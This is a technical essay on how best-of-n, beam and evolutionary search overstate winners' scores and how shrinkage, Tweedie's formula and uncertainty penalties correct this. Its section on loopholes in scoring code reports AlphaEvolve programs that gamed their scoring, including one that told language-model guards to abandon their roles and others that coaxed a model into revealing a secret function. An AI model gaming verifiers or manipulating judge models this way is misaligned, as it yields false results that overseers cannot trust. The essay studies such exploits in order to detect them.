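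A better step verifier also helps. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers to write out their reasoning about each step before judging it. In beam search on 100 MATH problems, their smallest verifier beat a conventional step scorer built on the same model by about 5 points, with roughly a hundredth of the step labels. Averaging four separate verifications added more than 5 points, so a good part of the remaining error was noise. But the verifier also made a systematic error. After judging one step wrong, it became more likely to reject later steps.

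### Loopholes in scoring code

Evolutionary search goes furthest in building on high scores. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of computer programs. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the better programs, code runs and scores the new versions, and the highest scorers become the starting point for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known results on most and improved on several.

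They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the scoring instead of real solutions. One source was code that tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. A function that must be positive can pass such a test and still be negative between the points. Another was scoring that relied partly on cheap, unreliable language models.

In one logic puzzle, the search reached an exploit by small steps. Each program had to find a $110 prize by questioning guards, some of whom lied. Cheap language models played the guards. The search soon produced a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misread its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later versions tried to manipulate the models, eventually telling them to abandon their assigned roles, and the average rose through $96,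 $98 and $103 to $110. The final program had a perfect score but would fail against guards who followed the rules. The first program was very unlikely to contain such an instruction by chance, but the search could reach it gradually because each rewrite started from a program that had already scored a little higher.

In a second game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a language model that had access to it. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but some questions led it to do so, and the best programs became quick at asking them. Georgiev and colleagues closed this loophole by limiting replies to "yes" or "no", though these were often wrong.

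*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes a similar problem in geometry. The aim was to find a formula whose value falls as a procedure simplifies a complicated shape. In early runs, AlphaEvolve produced formulas that used a signal of how long the procedure had been running, which gave no information about the shape. Bérczi blocked this by limiting the formula's inputs and requiring identical inputs to give identical outputs. Some perfect scores also reflected weak tests. After finding a counterexample to a related conjecture, Bérczi enlarged the test set from 71 cases to 100.

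Rewriting a model's instructions can produce exploits in the same way. Wahi reports a production system in which one rewrite raised a judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Gaps in the tests can mislead even when the search is not exploiting anything. Georgiev and colleagues searched for programs that tile square grids of any size with as few rectangles as possible, but tested them only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. The search found programs that were optimal on all of those sizes. When they ran one of these programs on other sizes, it gave inconsistent results.

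### Is the verifier comparing the candidates at all?

A verifier given the question can also solve it, so a good result from selection does not prove that the verifier judged the candidates well. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examines this with questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B answered each multiple-choice question eight times, and a second model received the video and picked an answer.

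The study uses two controls. Candidates-only scoring gives the verifier credit only if its pick is one of the answers the first model proposed. The Selection Increment is the verifier's accuracy when it chooses among the candidates minus its accuracy when it answers without seeing them. On the Video-Holmes benchmark, where a majority vote over the eight answers scored 58.9%, two of the verifiers gave these results:

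| Verifier | Accuracy alone | Accuracy when selecting | Selection Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 points |

The weaker verifier gained more from the candidates but still did worse than the vote. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the vote by 3.1 points, but under candidates-only scoring that lead was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. On another benchmark, TempCompass, selection by Muse Spark 1.1 beat the vote by 7.9 points, but Muse was about a point more accurate when it answered alone than when it selected. Reporting only the 7.9-point lead would have misattributed Muse's own ability to solve the questions to selection.

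Phi-3.5-Vision also favoured answers near the top of the list. On the EgoSchema benchmark, it picked option A more often than A was correct, by 4.4 points when it was given 16 video frames and by 8.0 points when it was given 48. For more capable verifiers, the gap stayed within 1.4 points. The excess came from replies that were just a letter, while replies in the requested format showed no significant preference for A. Shuffling the options before rescoring would expose this preference, while keeping them in the same order would probably reproduce it.

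### Diagnosing a suspicious winner

Four checks distinguish lucky scores, exploits and good answers. They work best on the winning answers from a hundred or more questions, because a single winner can be misleading.

1. Rescore the winners about ten times each, leaving out the first score. If the verifier gives the same score every time, vary something harmless, such as the wording of its instructions.
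2. Alter features that should not matter, such as layout, the order of the options or a restatement of the question. Remove the suspected feature from winners, and add it to ordinary answers and to answers known to be wrong.
3. Read the highest-scoring candidates, including those from a larger search than the one in normal use. In a pool of 6,400 answers, an exploit that occurs once in 1,000 should appear about six times, and probably near the top.
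4. Compare each winner with the median candidate for the same question, meaning the one in the middle of the ranking. Both come from the same model and question, so a difference that recurs across many questions shows what the verifier rewards.

| Check | Lucky score | Exploit | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scores | Fall towards the average | Stay high | Stay high |
| Remove the feature from the winner | No consistent change | Score falls | Score stays high |
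| Add the feature to a wrong answer | No consistent change | Score rises | No consistent change |
| Read the answer | Ordinary, with no obvious pattern | Wrong or padded, like other winners | Correct |
| Compare with median candidates | No recurring difference | The feature is more common in winners | Winners are correct more often |

Suppose 60 of 100 winners restate the question at length, compared with 30 of the 100 median candidates. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But thorough answers may both restate the question and be right more often, so the comparison alone does not prove an exploit. If adding a restatement to wrong answers raises their scores, the verifier is rewarding the restatement itself. The developer can then correct the verifier's instructions or training data, or use a selection rule that penalises unusual answers.

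If a careful reader finds no exploits in 3,000 randomly drawn answers, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers contain one that the reader would recognise. This limit applies to best-of-n, which draws from the same distribution. Beam search and evolutionary search can reach answers that the model would almost never write unaided, so for these methods the developer has to read the answers the search returns, and repeat this after increasing the search budget.

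## Shrinking scores towards the average

A developer can correct for luck in a winning score without running the verifier again by using shrinkage, which moves each score towards the average for similar candidates. Unreliable scores move the furthest. The method relies on estimates of how much true quality varies and how noisy the scores are, so it shrinks scores by the wrong amount when those estimates are wrong.

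### The posterior mean

Before the verifier scores a candidate, the only guide to its quality is how good the model's answers usually are. This is the prior, and in the normal model it is a normal distribution with average m and variance τ². The score x equals the candidate's quality plus an error with average zero and variance σ². Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible quality by the probability of seeing the score x at that quality. The result is the posterior, another normal distribution, with average

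posterior mean = (m/τ² + x/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²).

This is a weighted average of m and x, in which the more precise of the two counts for more. An equivalent form is

posterior mean = m + h(x − m), where h = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here h is the reliability from the earlier model of overstatement, so a candidate keeps a fraction h of its lead over the average. The posterior variance is hσ². If quality and error both have variance 1 and m is 0, a score of 2.5 gives a posterior mean of 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.71.

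Smith and Winkler recommended choosing by posterior mean because it removes the expected disappointment. Given any set of scores, the selected candidate's average quality is by definition its posterior mean, so the reported value is right on average. García Rasines, in *Notes. Week 5*, points out that this result holds for any selection criterion. But it requires a correct prior and a choice that depends only on the scores.

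Raw scores don't have this property, even if the verifier is unbiased, because the errors among candidates with the same high score average more than zero.

### Equal and unequal noise

If the verifier is equally noisy for every candidate, shrinkage moves every score the same fraction of the way towards the average, so the ranking stays the same and best-of-n returns the same answer. In the earlier example with 16 candidates, the winner's average score shrinks from 2.50 to 1.25, which is its average true quality.

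The corrected number is still useful for decisions about the winner. Suppose a developer could instead use an answer from a more expensive model, with a known quality of 1.5 on the same scale. The winner's raw score of 2.50 is above 1.5, but its posterior mean is below it.

If the noise differs between candidates, shrinkage can change which one wins. Suppose quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

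| Candidate | Score | Error variance | Reliability | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Best-of-2 on raw scores returns B, but A has an 88% probability of being the better answer. B would need a score above 10 to overtake A.

Shrinkage also fixes the earlier example, in which eight good answers with small errors competed against eight worthless ones with large errors. Best-of-16 returned a worthless answer about 80% of the time. Suppose the developer knows how noisy each score is and uses a normal prior with the pool's true average of 0.5 and variance of 0.25. Shrinkage then leaves the precise scores with half their distance from the average and the noisy ones with 6%, and a worthless answer wins less than 1% of the time.

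Test scores are often unequally noisy. Suppose one program passed all 5 of the tests that ran before a time limit, and another passed 95 of 100. If the model's programs pass 60% of tests on average, and the prior carries as much weight as ten tests, the first program's estimated pass rate is (6 + 5)/(10 + 5), or 73%, and the second's is (6 + 95)/(10 + 100), or 92%. The second program therefore ranks higher, even though the first passed every test that ran.

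### Estimating the prior from the scores

Developers seldom know the prior, but they have many scores. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from those scores and then apply Bayes' rule as if the estimate were the true prior.

The best-known example is the James–Stein estimator. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* gives its basic form for p scores x₁ to x_p, each with an error variance of 1. It multiplies every score by

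1 − (p − 2)/(x₁² + … + x_p²).

With at least three scores, the shrunken scores have a smaller expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are. This surprised statisticians because the true values can be unrelated. An empirical Bayes interpretation helps explain it. If the true values come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the fraction in the formula estimates the share of the variance that is noise. A common refinement sets the multiplier to zero whenever it would be negative.

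Another version shrinks scores towards the group average instead of towards zero. It measures each score from that average and replaces p − 2 with p − 3, so it needs at least four scores. According to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, Hwang proposed it for estimating the effect of the best treatment in a clinical trial. In the earlier example, a judge had a noise variance of 40 and gave 16 answers an average score of 60. If the squared distances from that average add up to 1,500, each score keeps 1 − 13 × 40/1,500, or 65%, of its distance from the average. A winning score of 78 becomes 72. That is still above the winner's expected quality of 68, because noise is only part of the judge's error.

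One question's candidates are a small sample for estimating the variance of the scores. With 16 normally distributed scores, the estimate is typically off by 37%. Pooling the scores from 200 such questions, after subtracting each question's own average, reduces the error to 2.6%, provided that the questions have similar spreads.

### Tweedie's formula

The James–Stein estimator applies one multiplier to every score. Tweedie's formula allows the correction to vary with the score and works for any prior, as long as the errors are normal with a known variance σ²:

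posterior mean = x + σ² × (slope of log f at x),

where f is the density of the scores, meaning how common each score is. The formula contains only the distribution of scores, so nobody has to specify the prior. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, proposed it as a correction for the largest of many estimates. The name comes from a communication by the statistician Tweedie that Robbins reported in 1956, though *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling* (2025) notes that Dyson had already introduced the correction in 1926.

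The slope matters because it shows whether more candidates lie just below a score or just above it. If scores become rarer as they rise, an answer scoring 78 is more likely to be a slightly worse answer scored too high than a slightly better one scored too low. Suppose the error variance is 25 and each extra point makes a score 10% rarer. The slope of log f is then −0.105, and the formula subtracts 2.6 points.

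If the scores are normally distributed, the slope is −(x − m)/(τ² + σ²), and the formula reduces to the straight-line shrinkage above. James–Stein estimation applies this shrinkage using an average and variance for that normal curve estimated from the data.

In practice, an analyst sorts the scores into narrow bins, fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the counts, and finds the curve's slope. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014) applies this method to a comparison of gene activity in 52 prostate cancer patients and 50 healthy people. The gene with the largest measured difference had a value of 5.29, which the formula reduced to 4.09.

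The method needs a large pool of scores. García Rasines describes simulations in which Efron used 1,000 estimates at a time, many more than the candidates in an ordinary best-of-n search. Scores are also sparsest at the top, so the fitted slope is least certain at the winner's score.

A badly fitted curve can give impossible answers. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) explains that the fitted density must be one that some valid prior could produce once normal errors are added. A corrected value that falls as the score rises is one sign of a bad fit, because a correct posterior mean never falls as the score rises when the errors are normal and have the same variance.

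Some candidates' scores should shrink towards a different average from others. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) extends Tweedie's formula to use other facts about each case, by replacing the overall density of scores with the density among similar cases. For a verifier, the extra fact might be an answer's length. If very long answers usually score lower, a very long answer with a high score would shrink towards the average for very long answers.

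### Scores that are probabilities

A normal distribution poorly describes the errors in a score between 0 and 1. *Irrational Exuberance* (James, Radchenko and Rava, 2019) adapts Tweedie's formula to probabilities. Its example is an investor who buys only bonds with an estimated default risk of 0.001. In the paper's simulation, every estimate was unbiased, but the bonds with that estimate had an average true risk of 0.004.

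They assume that the estimates follow a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, around each true probability. A constant γ sets how noisy the estimates are. The average true probability behind an estimate u is then

u + γ[u(1 − u) × (slope of log f at u) + 1 − 2u].

If estimates near u are about equally common, the slope is zero and the correction is γ(1 − 2u). With γ = 0.05, an estimate of 0.98 becomes 0.93, which more than triples the estimated chance of being wrong, from 2% to about 7%.

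James and colleagues argue that such relative errors are what matter. A patient would probably make the same decision about surgery whether the risk of death was 25% or 26%, but might decide differently if it was 1% rather than 0.01%. They therefore move the estimate slightly closer to 0.5 than the posterior mean, by an amount that grows with the remaining uncertainty. To guard against overconfidence, they accept that the estimate will no longer be right on average.

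### Does selection call for a further correction?

Statisticians disagree about whether a posterior mean needs another adjustment when someone has picked the case for its high score. Dawid argued in 1994 that it doesn't, because the posterior already accounts for all the data, so the reason for picking a case makes no difference.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, tested this with simulated drugs whose true effects had a variance of 1 and whose measurements had an error variance of 4. By the formula, a drug's expected true effect is 20% of its measured effect. Senn drew 500 drugs at random and selected another 500, each with the highest measurement in a group of ten. The fitted percentages were 19% for the random drugs and 20% for the selected ones, so a given measurement predicted about the same true effect in both groups.

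Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, objects that the answer depends on how the selection works. In one example, students' abilities and the errors in their test scores both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and colleges admit only students with scores above 0. For an admitted student with a score of 1, a professor should estimate an ability of 0.5, the usual posterior mean. Now suppose a teacher takes a particular student, whatever that student's ability, and sees only the student's scores above 0. A score of 1 then implies an ability of about 0.1, because even a weak student will eventually score above 0.

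In the professor's case, the student and the score are redrawn together, while in the teacher's case the student is drawn once and only the score is redrawn, in both cases until a draw qualifies. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) reports Yekutieli's view that Dawid's conclusion tacitly assumes the professor's case.

Best-of-n matches the professor's case, because the model draws a new candidate each time and the verifier scores it once. The ordinary posterior mean therefore needs no further adjustment. The teacher's case would arise if a developer kept rescoring one answer until it passed a threshold and then reported only the passing score. That score would need the adjustment, though keeping all the scores would be better.

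Yekutieli also simulates what happens without a real prior. Of 100,000 cases, 932 had measurements extreme enough to select. With the correct prior, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so for 95.3% of the selected cases. With a flat prior, which treats every true value as equally plausible and so shrinks nothing, the intervals contained the true value for 95.1% of all cases but only 65.4% of the selected ones. An overoptimistic prior causes similar problems. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* quotes the inventors of one shrinkage method for clinical trials, who warn that it "works best in the hands of prior specifiers who are realists by nature."

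Dawid also warned that the usual convenient priors assume too much. In Senn's first simulation, the analyst knows the distribution of drug effects, so the other nine drugs provide no information about the winner. Senn then considers drugs from one chemical family whose average effect is unknown. Suppose that 0.8 of the variance in true effects lies between families and 0.2 within them, and that the error variance is 0.5. One drug has a measured effect of 3, and any relatives tested average 1. Senn's formula gives an estimate of 2.00 for the drug's true effect with no relatives tested, 1.85 with one, 1.71 with four and 1.58 with 99.

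Candidates for the same question resemble such a family. Because questions vary in difficulty, it is usually better to shrink a candidate's score towards the average for its question than towards the average over all questions.

### Rewritten instructions scored on a few questions

Hu and Tang ran the most direct test of these ideas with language models, in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. They scored each version by the share of a small set of questions that the model answered correctly, so the error in the scores is sampling noise rather than the systematic mistakes of a learned judge.

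In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four questions it had answered wrongly, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The program kept the best version if it beat the current instruction on a selection set of 16 to 256 questions, a rule that Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. Most runs lasted 20 rounds and reused the same selection set throughout. The estimates of true accuracy came from 600 other questions. The tasks were GSM8K, TREC (sorting questions into 50 types) and Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types).

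The prior is important because most new versions after the first round were worse than the current instruction. Only 4% to 39% improved on it, depending on the setting.

Shrinkage worked well for the winner of a single round. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the 600 questions, they estimated reliability from the small set's results alone. With 16 questions in the small set, winners' measured leads over the average candidate in their round were too large by an average of 5.0 percentage points. After shrinkage, the average error was within 0.6 points, though individual winners could still be much further off.

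They also used a prior from separate pilot runs to predict how much changes accepted in the first round of a run would be overstated. At 16 questions, the predicted overstatement averaged 9.0 points and the measured overstatement averaged 9.1. The two agreed much less closely in individual settings. In one, the prediction was 5.9 points and the measured figure was 1.9, and in another they were 7.0 and 12.9, though both measurements came from only a few changes.

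Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with a plan fixed in advance. Each cell below is an average of eight runs with greedy acceptance. Overstatement is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on the 600 questions.

| Model and task | True gain, 16 questions | True gain, 256 questions | Overstatement, 16 questions | Overstatement, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
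| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final scores were too high by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. More questions clearly improved the instructions themselves only on TREC.

The overstatement persisted when a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an already good instruction. With 16 questions, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but true accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by 0.2 on Banking77. GEPA, a published program for improving instructions, also overstated its gain on Banking77 with 16 questions. Its selection scores implied a gain of 18.8 points, but the true gain was 1.2.

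### Why better decisions did not produce better runs

Bayes' rule also gives a threshold for accepting a change. If the noise is independent for each candidate, the best rule for a single round is to accept the winner when its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a proposal, s² is the variance of those effects and e² is the noise variance. In one of the pilot priors, later proposals on TREC had an average effect of −9.4 points and a standard deviation of 7.1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 8 points, a plausible figure for 16 questions, the threshold is about 12 points. The search should then accept a new instruction only if the model answers at least two more of the 16 questions correctly with it.

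Hu and Tang tested a version of this rule, the Bayes gate, which accepts a change only if its posterior mean and its measured gain are both positive. In single decisions on fresh sets of 16 questions, it beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it accepted changes in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. More than half of the changes that either rule accepted were harmful.

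Over whole runs with 16 reused questions, the advantage disappeared. The Bayes gate finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.1. Select-then-confirm picks a winner on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. It finished 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.2. Chance could explain either deficit, but the study does not support using these rules to improve a run.

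A possible reason is that reusing the questions already makes greedy acceptance cautious. The current instruction was accepted partly because of luck on those questions, so a new version has to beat an inflated score. A stricter threshold may then block real improvements. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this explanation but did not isolate the cause.

In an ordinary best-of-n search, no current answer keeps a lucky score from one round to the next, so the search is closer to the single decisions, where shrinkage did help. The whole-run results are a reason for caution in evolutionary searches that keep building on their winners.

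Shrinkage also only partly corrected a run's reported gain. Across 151 runs with 16 questions, the reported gain was too high by 10.8 points on average, and shrinkage cut this to 0.7. But errors in particular settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The typical error for one run (the root mean square) fell only from 15.5 to 10.7 points. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions reduced it to 5.7.

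### Errors that the pool cannot reveal

Those remaining errors arose because all the candidates in a run were tested on the same 16 questions. If a line of instructions happens to suit those questions, every new version can inherit the advantage, and comparing the versions won't reveal it. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) notes that Efron's method assumes independent estimates.

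Correcting a shared error takes information from outside the pool. Hu and Tang derive the posterior mean for this case. In the notation used here, with n candidates, a pool average of x̄, an error variance of σ² for each candidate's own error and a variance of c² for the shared error, it is

m + h(x − x̄) + [τ²/(τ² + σ² + nc²)] × (x̄ − m).

The second term shrinks the candidate's lead within the pool, and the third shrinks the pool's lead over the prior average. Suppose m is 0, τ² is 1, and σ² and c² are both 0.5. If 16 candidates average 1 and the winner scores 2.5, the estimate is 1.1. Shrinking only towards the pool average would give 2.0. The difference comes entirely from m and c², which the developer must learn from other questions or from labels. The formula also assumes that candidates have the same average quality on every question, so it would wrongly lower the estimate for a pool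 that scored well because the question was easy.

Exploits are a harder problem, because a prior fitted to typical answers contains almost no information about them. Suppose quality and noise both have a variance of 1, and one answer in 1,000 is an exploit with a quality of 0 and a systematic error that adds 5 to its score. Among answers that score 5, about 42% are exploits, and the average quality is 1.4. Linear shrinkage fitted to ordinary answers gives an estimate of 2.5.

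Tweedie's formula does worse here, even with the exact distribution of scores. It gives 3.6, because the exploits make high scores more common, which flattens the slope. The formula removes only noise, so its result is the average score these answers would get if the verifier scored them many times, and that average still includes the exploits' extra 5 points.

Measuring noise by rescoring can make matters even worse, because an exploit that gets nearly the same score every time appears very reliable. If its score is 4 and its measured error variance is 0.25, its posterior mean is 3.2, which is higher than that of both candidates in the earlier table.

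The tails of the two distributions matter too. The table repeats the earlier example of a score of 10 and adds a case where true quality has the heavy tail. As before, the normal distributions have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the heavy-tailed ones are Student t distributions with three degrees of freedom.

| True quality | Verifier's errors | Posterior mean for a score of 10 |
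|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5.0 |
| Heavy-tailed | Normal | 9.6 |
| Normal | Heavy-tailed | 0.4 |

In the second row, outstanding answers are common enough that a score of 10 almost entirely reflects quality. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* also treats the choice between priors with different tails as substantive, with measurable effects. A few hundred ordinary scores can't show which prior is right, because they contain hardly any extreme values. Labels for some of the highest-scoring candidates would be more informative.

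### Bayesian reward models under best-of-n

A reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) tested this with best-of-n. Ordinary training gives each weight in a network a single value. The paper used a Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution around the trained values. This distribution is narrow where the training data constrain the weights tightly. Each answer's reward then also has a normal distribution, which should be wider for answers unlike those in the training data.

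As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model supplied the gold reward. A 1.4-billion-parameter model generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 70-million-parameter reward model selected among them. With ordinary scores, the gold reward eventually fell as n grew. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each score reduced this fall considerably. Penalties based on the variance and on the standard deviation worked about equally well, though the variance was perhaps slightly better at smaller n.

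Although the method is Bayesian, it does not shrink scores towards an average. Its prior describes the network's weights, not how good the model's answers usually are. The method centres the distribution for each answer on the ordinary score, so choosing by the mean of that distribution would return the same answers as before. The whole improvement therefore came from the penalty, which acts as a lower confidence bound.

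Later designs also attach uncertainty to rewards. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that separate noise in the preference data from the model's lack of knowledge. It also proposes one that infers a distribution over rewards from a few example preferences given at the time of use. That could help when users want different things from the same model, but a flawed response that the reward model overrates with little uncertainty would still get a high score.

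## Penalising doubtful scores and combining verifiers

The uncertainty penalty that helped Yang and colleagues' reward models also works without Bayesian statistics. A developer can subtract a penalty from any score that looks unreliable. The usual signs are that the answer is unlike those the verifier normally scores, or that several verifiers disagree about it. This method misses answers that look familiar and that every verifier overrates.

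### Lower confidence bounds

A lower confidence bound is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of a candidate's quality:

lower bound = score − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets how cautious the rule is. The program returns the candidate with the highest bound. If all the scores are equally uncertain, they all fall by the same amount and the choice stays the same.

A posterior mean is a best guess, so it moves a doubtful score towards the average, whereas a lower confidence bound always moves it down, which can change which answer wins. Suppose an ordinary answer has a posterior mean of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an unusual one has a posterior mean of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.0. With λ = 1, each bound is one standard deviation below the mean, giving 0.8 and 0.5, so the ordinary answer wins even though the unusual one has a 69% chance of being better. This choice makes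 sense if a bad answer does more harm than a good one does good, or if the developer doubts that the prior covers unusual answers.

The bound also comes with a guarantee. If no candidate's bound is above its true quality, then

best's quality − winner's quality ≤ best's quality − winner's bound ≤ best's quality − best's bound.

The first inequality holds because the winner's quality is at least its bound, and the second because the winner has the highest bound. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the bound underrates the best candidate. This limit holds however much the verifier overrates the others, as long as the penalty covers the error. But if the best candidate is unusual, its penalty is large and the loss may be too.

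In the normal model, a penalty could improve selection if the developer can measure the size of each error, even without knowing its direction. Subtracting that size from the score corrects the score of every overrated answer and lowers the score of every underrated one further. About half of the candidates then have correct scores and none has a score that is too high, so the winner is at least as good as the best of that half. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the winner among 16 candidates has an average quality of at least 1.40, compared with 1.25 for ordinary best-of-n and 1.77 for a perfect verifier. With 256 candidates, the average is at least 2.59, compared with 2.00 for best-of-n and 2.83 for a perfect verifier.

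In practice nobody can measure the size of an error without knowing the true quality, so the method depends on finding a good substitute.

### Using unfamiliarity as the penalty

*From Curiosity to Caution* penalises answers that are unlike the model's typical ones. Its method, called caution, reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards a program for reaching situations it cannot predict. It has five steps:

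1. Take the first few layers of the reward model (ten in the main experiments) and freeze them. For any question and answer, these layers produce a list of numbers, or features, from which the later layers calculate the score.
2. Have the language model answer a set of training questions. Nobody needs to label the answers.
3. Train a second network, the predictor, to produce the same features for those answers.
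4. For each new candidate, measure the squared difference between the predictor's output and the actual features. This error should be small for typical answers and larger for unusual ones.
5. Put the scores and the errors on a common scale, subtract the weighted error from the score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers to each question, and a small reward model trained on conversations from the OpenAssistant project (OASST) scored them. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K training questions. The tests used other GSM8K questions, the harder problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table lists the peak, which is the highest accuracy at any number of answers, and then the accuracy at 512.

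| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall and also raised the peak. On one question, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th to first.

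The weight λ in these experiments runs from 0, which ignores the penalty, to 1, which ignores the reward model. On GSM8K, weights of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best, with an accuracy of 80% to 81% at 512 candidates, while a weight of 0.2 gave only 72.5%. (The paper gives its main setting as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but the results match 0.8.)

Accuracy depends on which features the predictor learns to imitate. When it imitated a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's layers, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. Predictors with the same structure as the reward model's layers had about half the prediction error of simpler ones but selected slightly worse answers, probably because they could also reproduce the features of unusual answers.

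### Why the penalty alone sometimes did best

Selecting by the penalty alone returns the most typical answer without judging its quality. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, this beat combining the penalty with the reward model's scores, so including the scores made the selection worse.

On BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as the number of candidates grew. A score with no information would have left accuracy unchanged, so the highest scores were strong evidence that an answer was wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* attributes this to problems much harder than those the reward model was trained on, where the model rewarded a convincing style rather than correct reasoning. A penalty can only partly repair such a score, so a developer who sees this pattern should replace the reward model instead of tuning λ.

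Some of the penalty's success may come from formatting. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number in a set form, and the paper notes that some answers with the right number did not follow it. The predictor learned from answers that commonly did, so the penalty helps filter out the rest. A simple format check might have produced part of the gain, but the paper does not test one. The results also come from one small language model and mainly one reward model, so it is unclear how much the penalty would help with a stronger verifier.

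### What the theorem assumes

The paper proves that caution can beat ordinary best-of-n by a margin that grows in proportion to √(log n). The proof relies on these assumptions:

- Each answer is a list of numerical features, and the features of the model's answers are normally distributed.
- True quality is a weighted sum of a few familiar features, and nothing else affects it.
- The reward model weights the familiar features correctly but also gives weight to unfamiliar ones, which vary independently of the familiar ones.
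- The predictor trains only on answers without unfamiliar features and learns to reproduce its target perfectly on them. Its error then measures how much of an answer is unfamiliar.
- λ is large enough to cancel the reward model's mistaken weights.

This is again the normal model, in which ordinary best-of-n captures a fixed share of the possible gain. Caution's loss stays below a fixed limit as n grows, so its share approaches 100%. But ordinary best-of-n also keeps improving with n in this model, so the theorem does not explain the declines in the table.

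The case for penalising unfamiliar features depends mostly on the second assumption, that these features never affect quality. If that holds, the penalty does little harm. A correct proof that uses an unusual method violates the assumption, and the penalty may rule it out for the same reason that it rules out an exploit.

### Combining several verifiers

Disagreement between verifiers is another possible measure of uncertainty. A program can combine their scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting their spread from the average. In this invented example, three verifiers score four answers, and the spread is the standard deviation of each answer's three scores.

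| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, ordinary method | 0.70, 0.72, 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Right, unusual method | 0.95, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Wrong, exploits one verifier | 0.99, 0.60, 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Wrong, exploits all three | 0.90, 0.88, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Averaging ranks the answer that exploits one verifier above the ordinary correct answer. The two cautious rules rank it below, but they also penalise the correct answer that uses the unusual method. The answer that exploits every verifier ranks first under all three rules.

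In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that using a group of reward models helps reduce overoptimization. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that such groups reduce exploits but don't eliminate them, because the models in a group share some errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* adds that training several reward models is often too expensive.

### How shared errors limit an average

A short calculation shows the effect of shared errors. Suppose each of m verifiers has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Each error then behaves like the sum of a part that all the verifiers share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the scores divides only the second part by m:

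error variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m.

The table applies this formula to the normal model, with a variance of 1 for both true quality and each verifier's error. The possible gain is the gain a perfect verifier would achieve.

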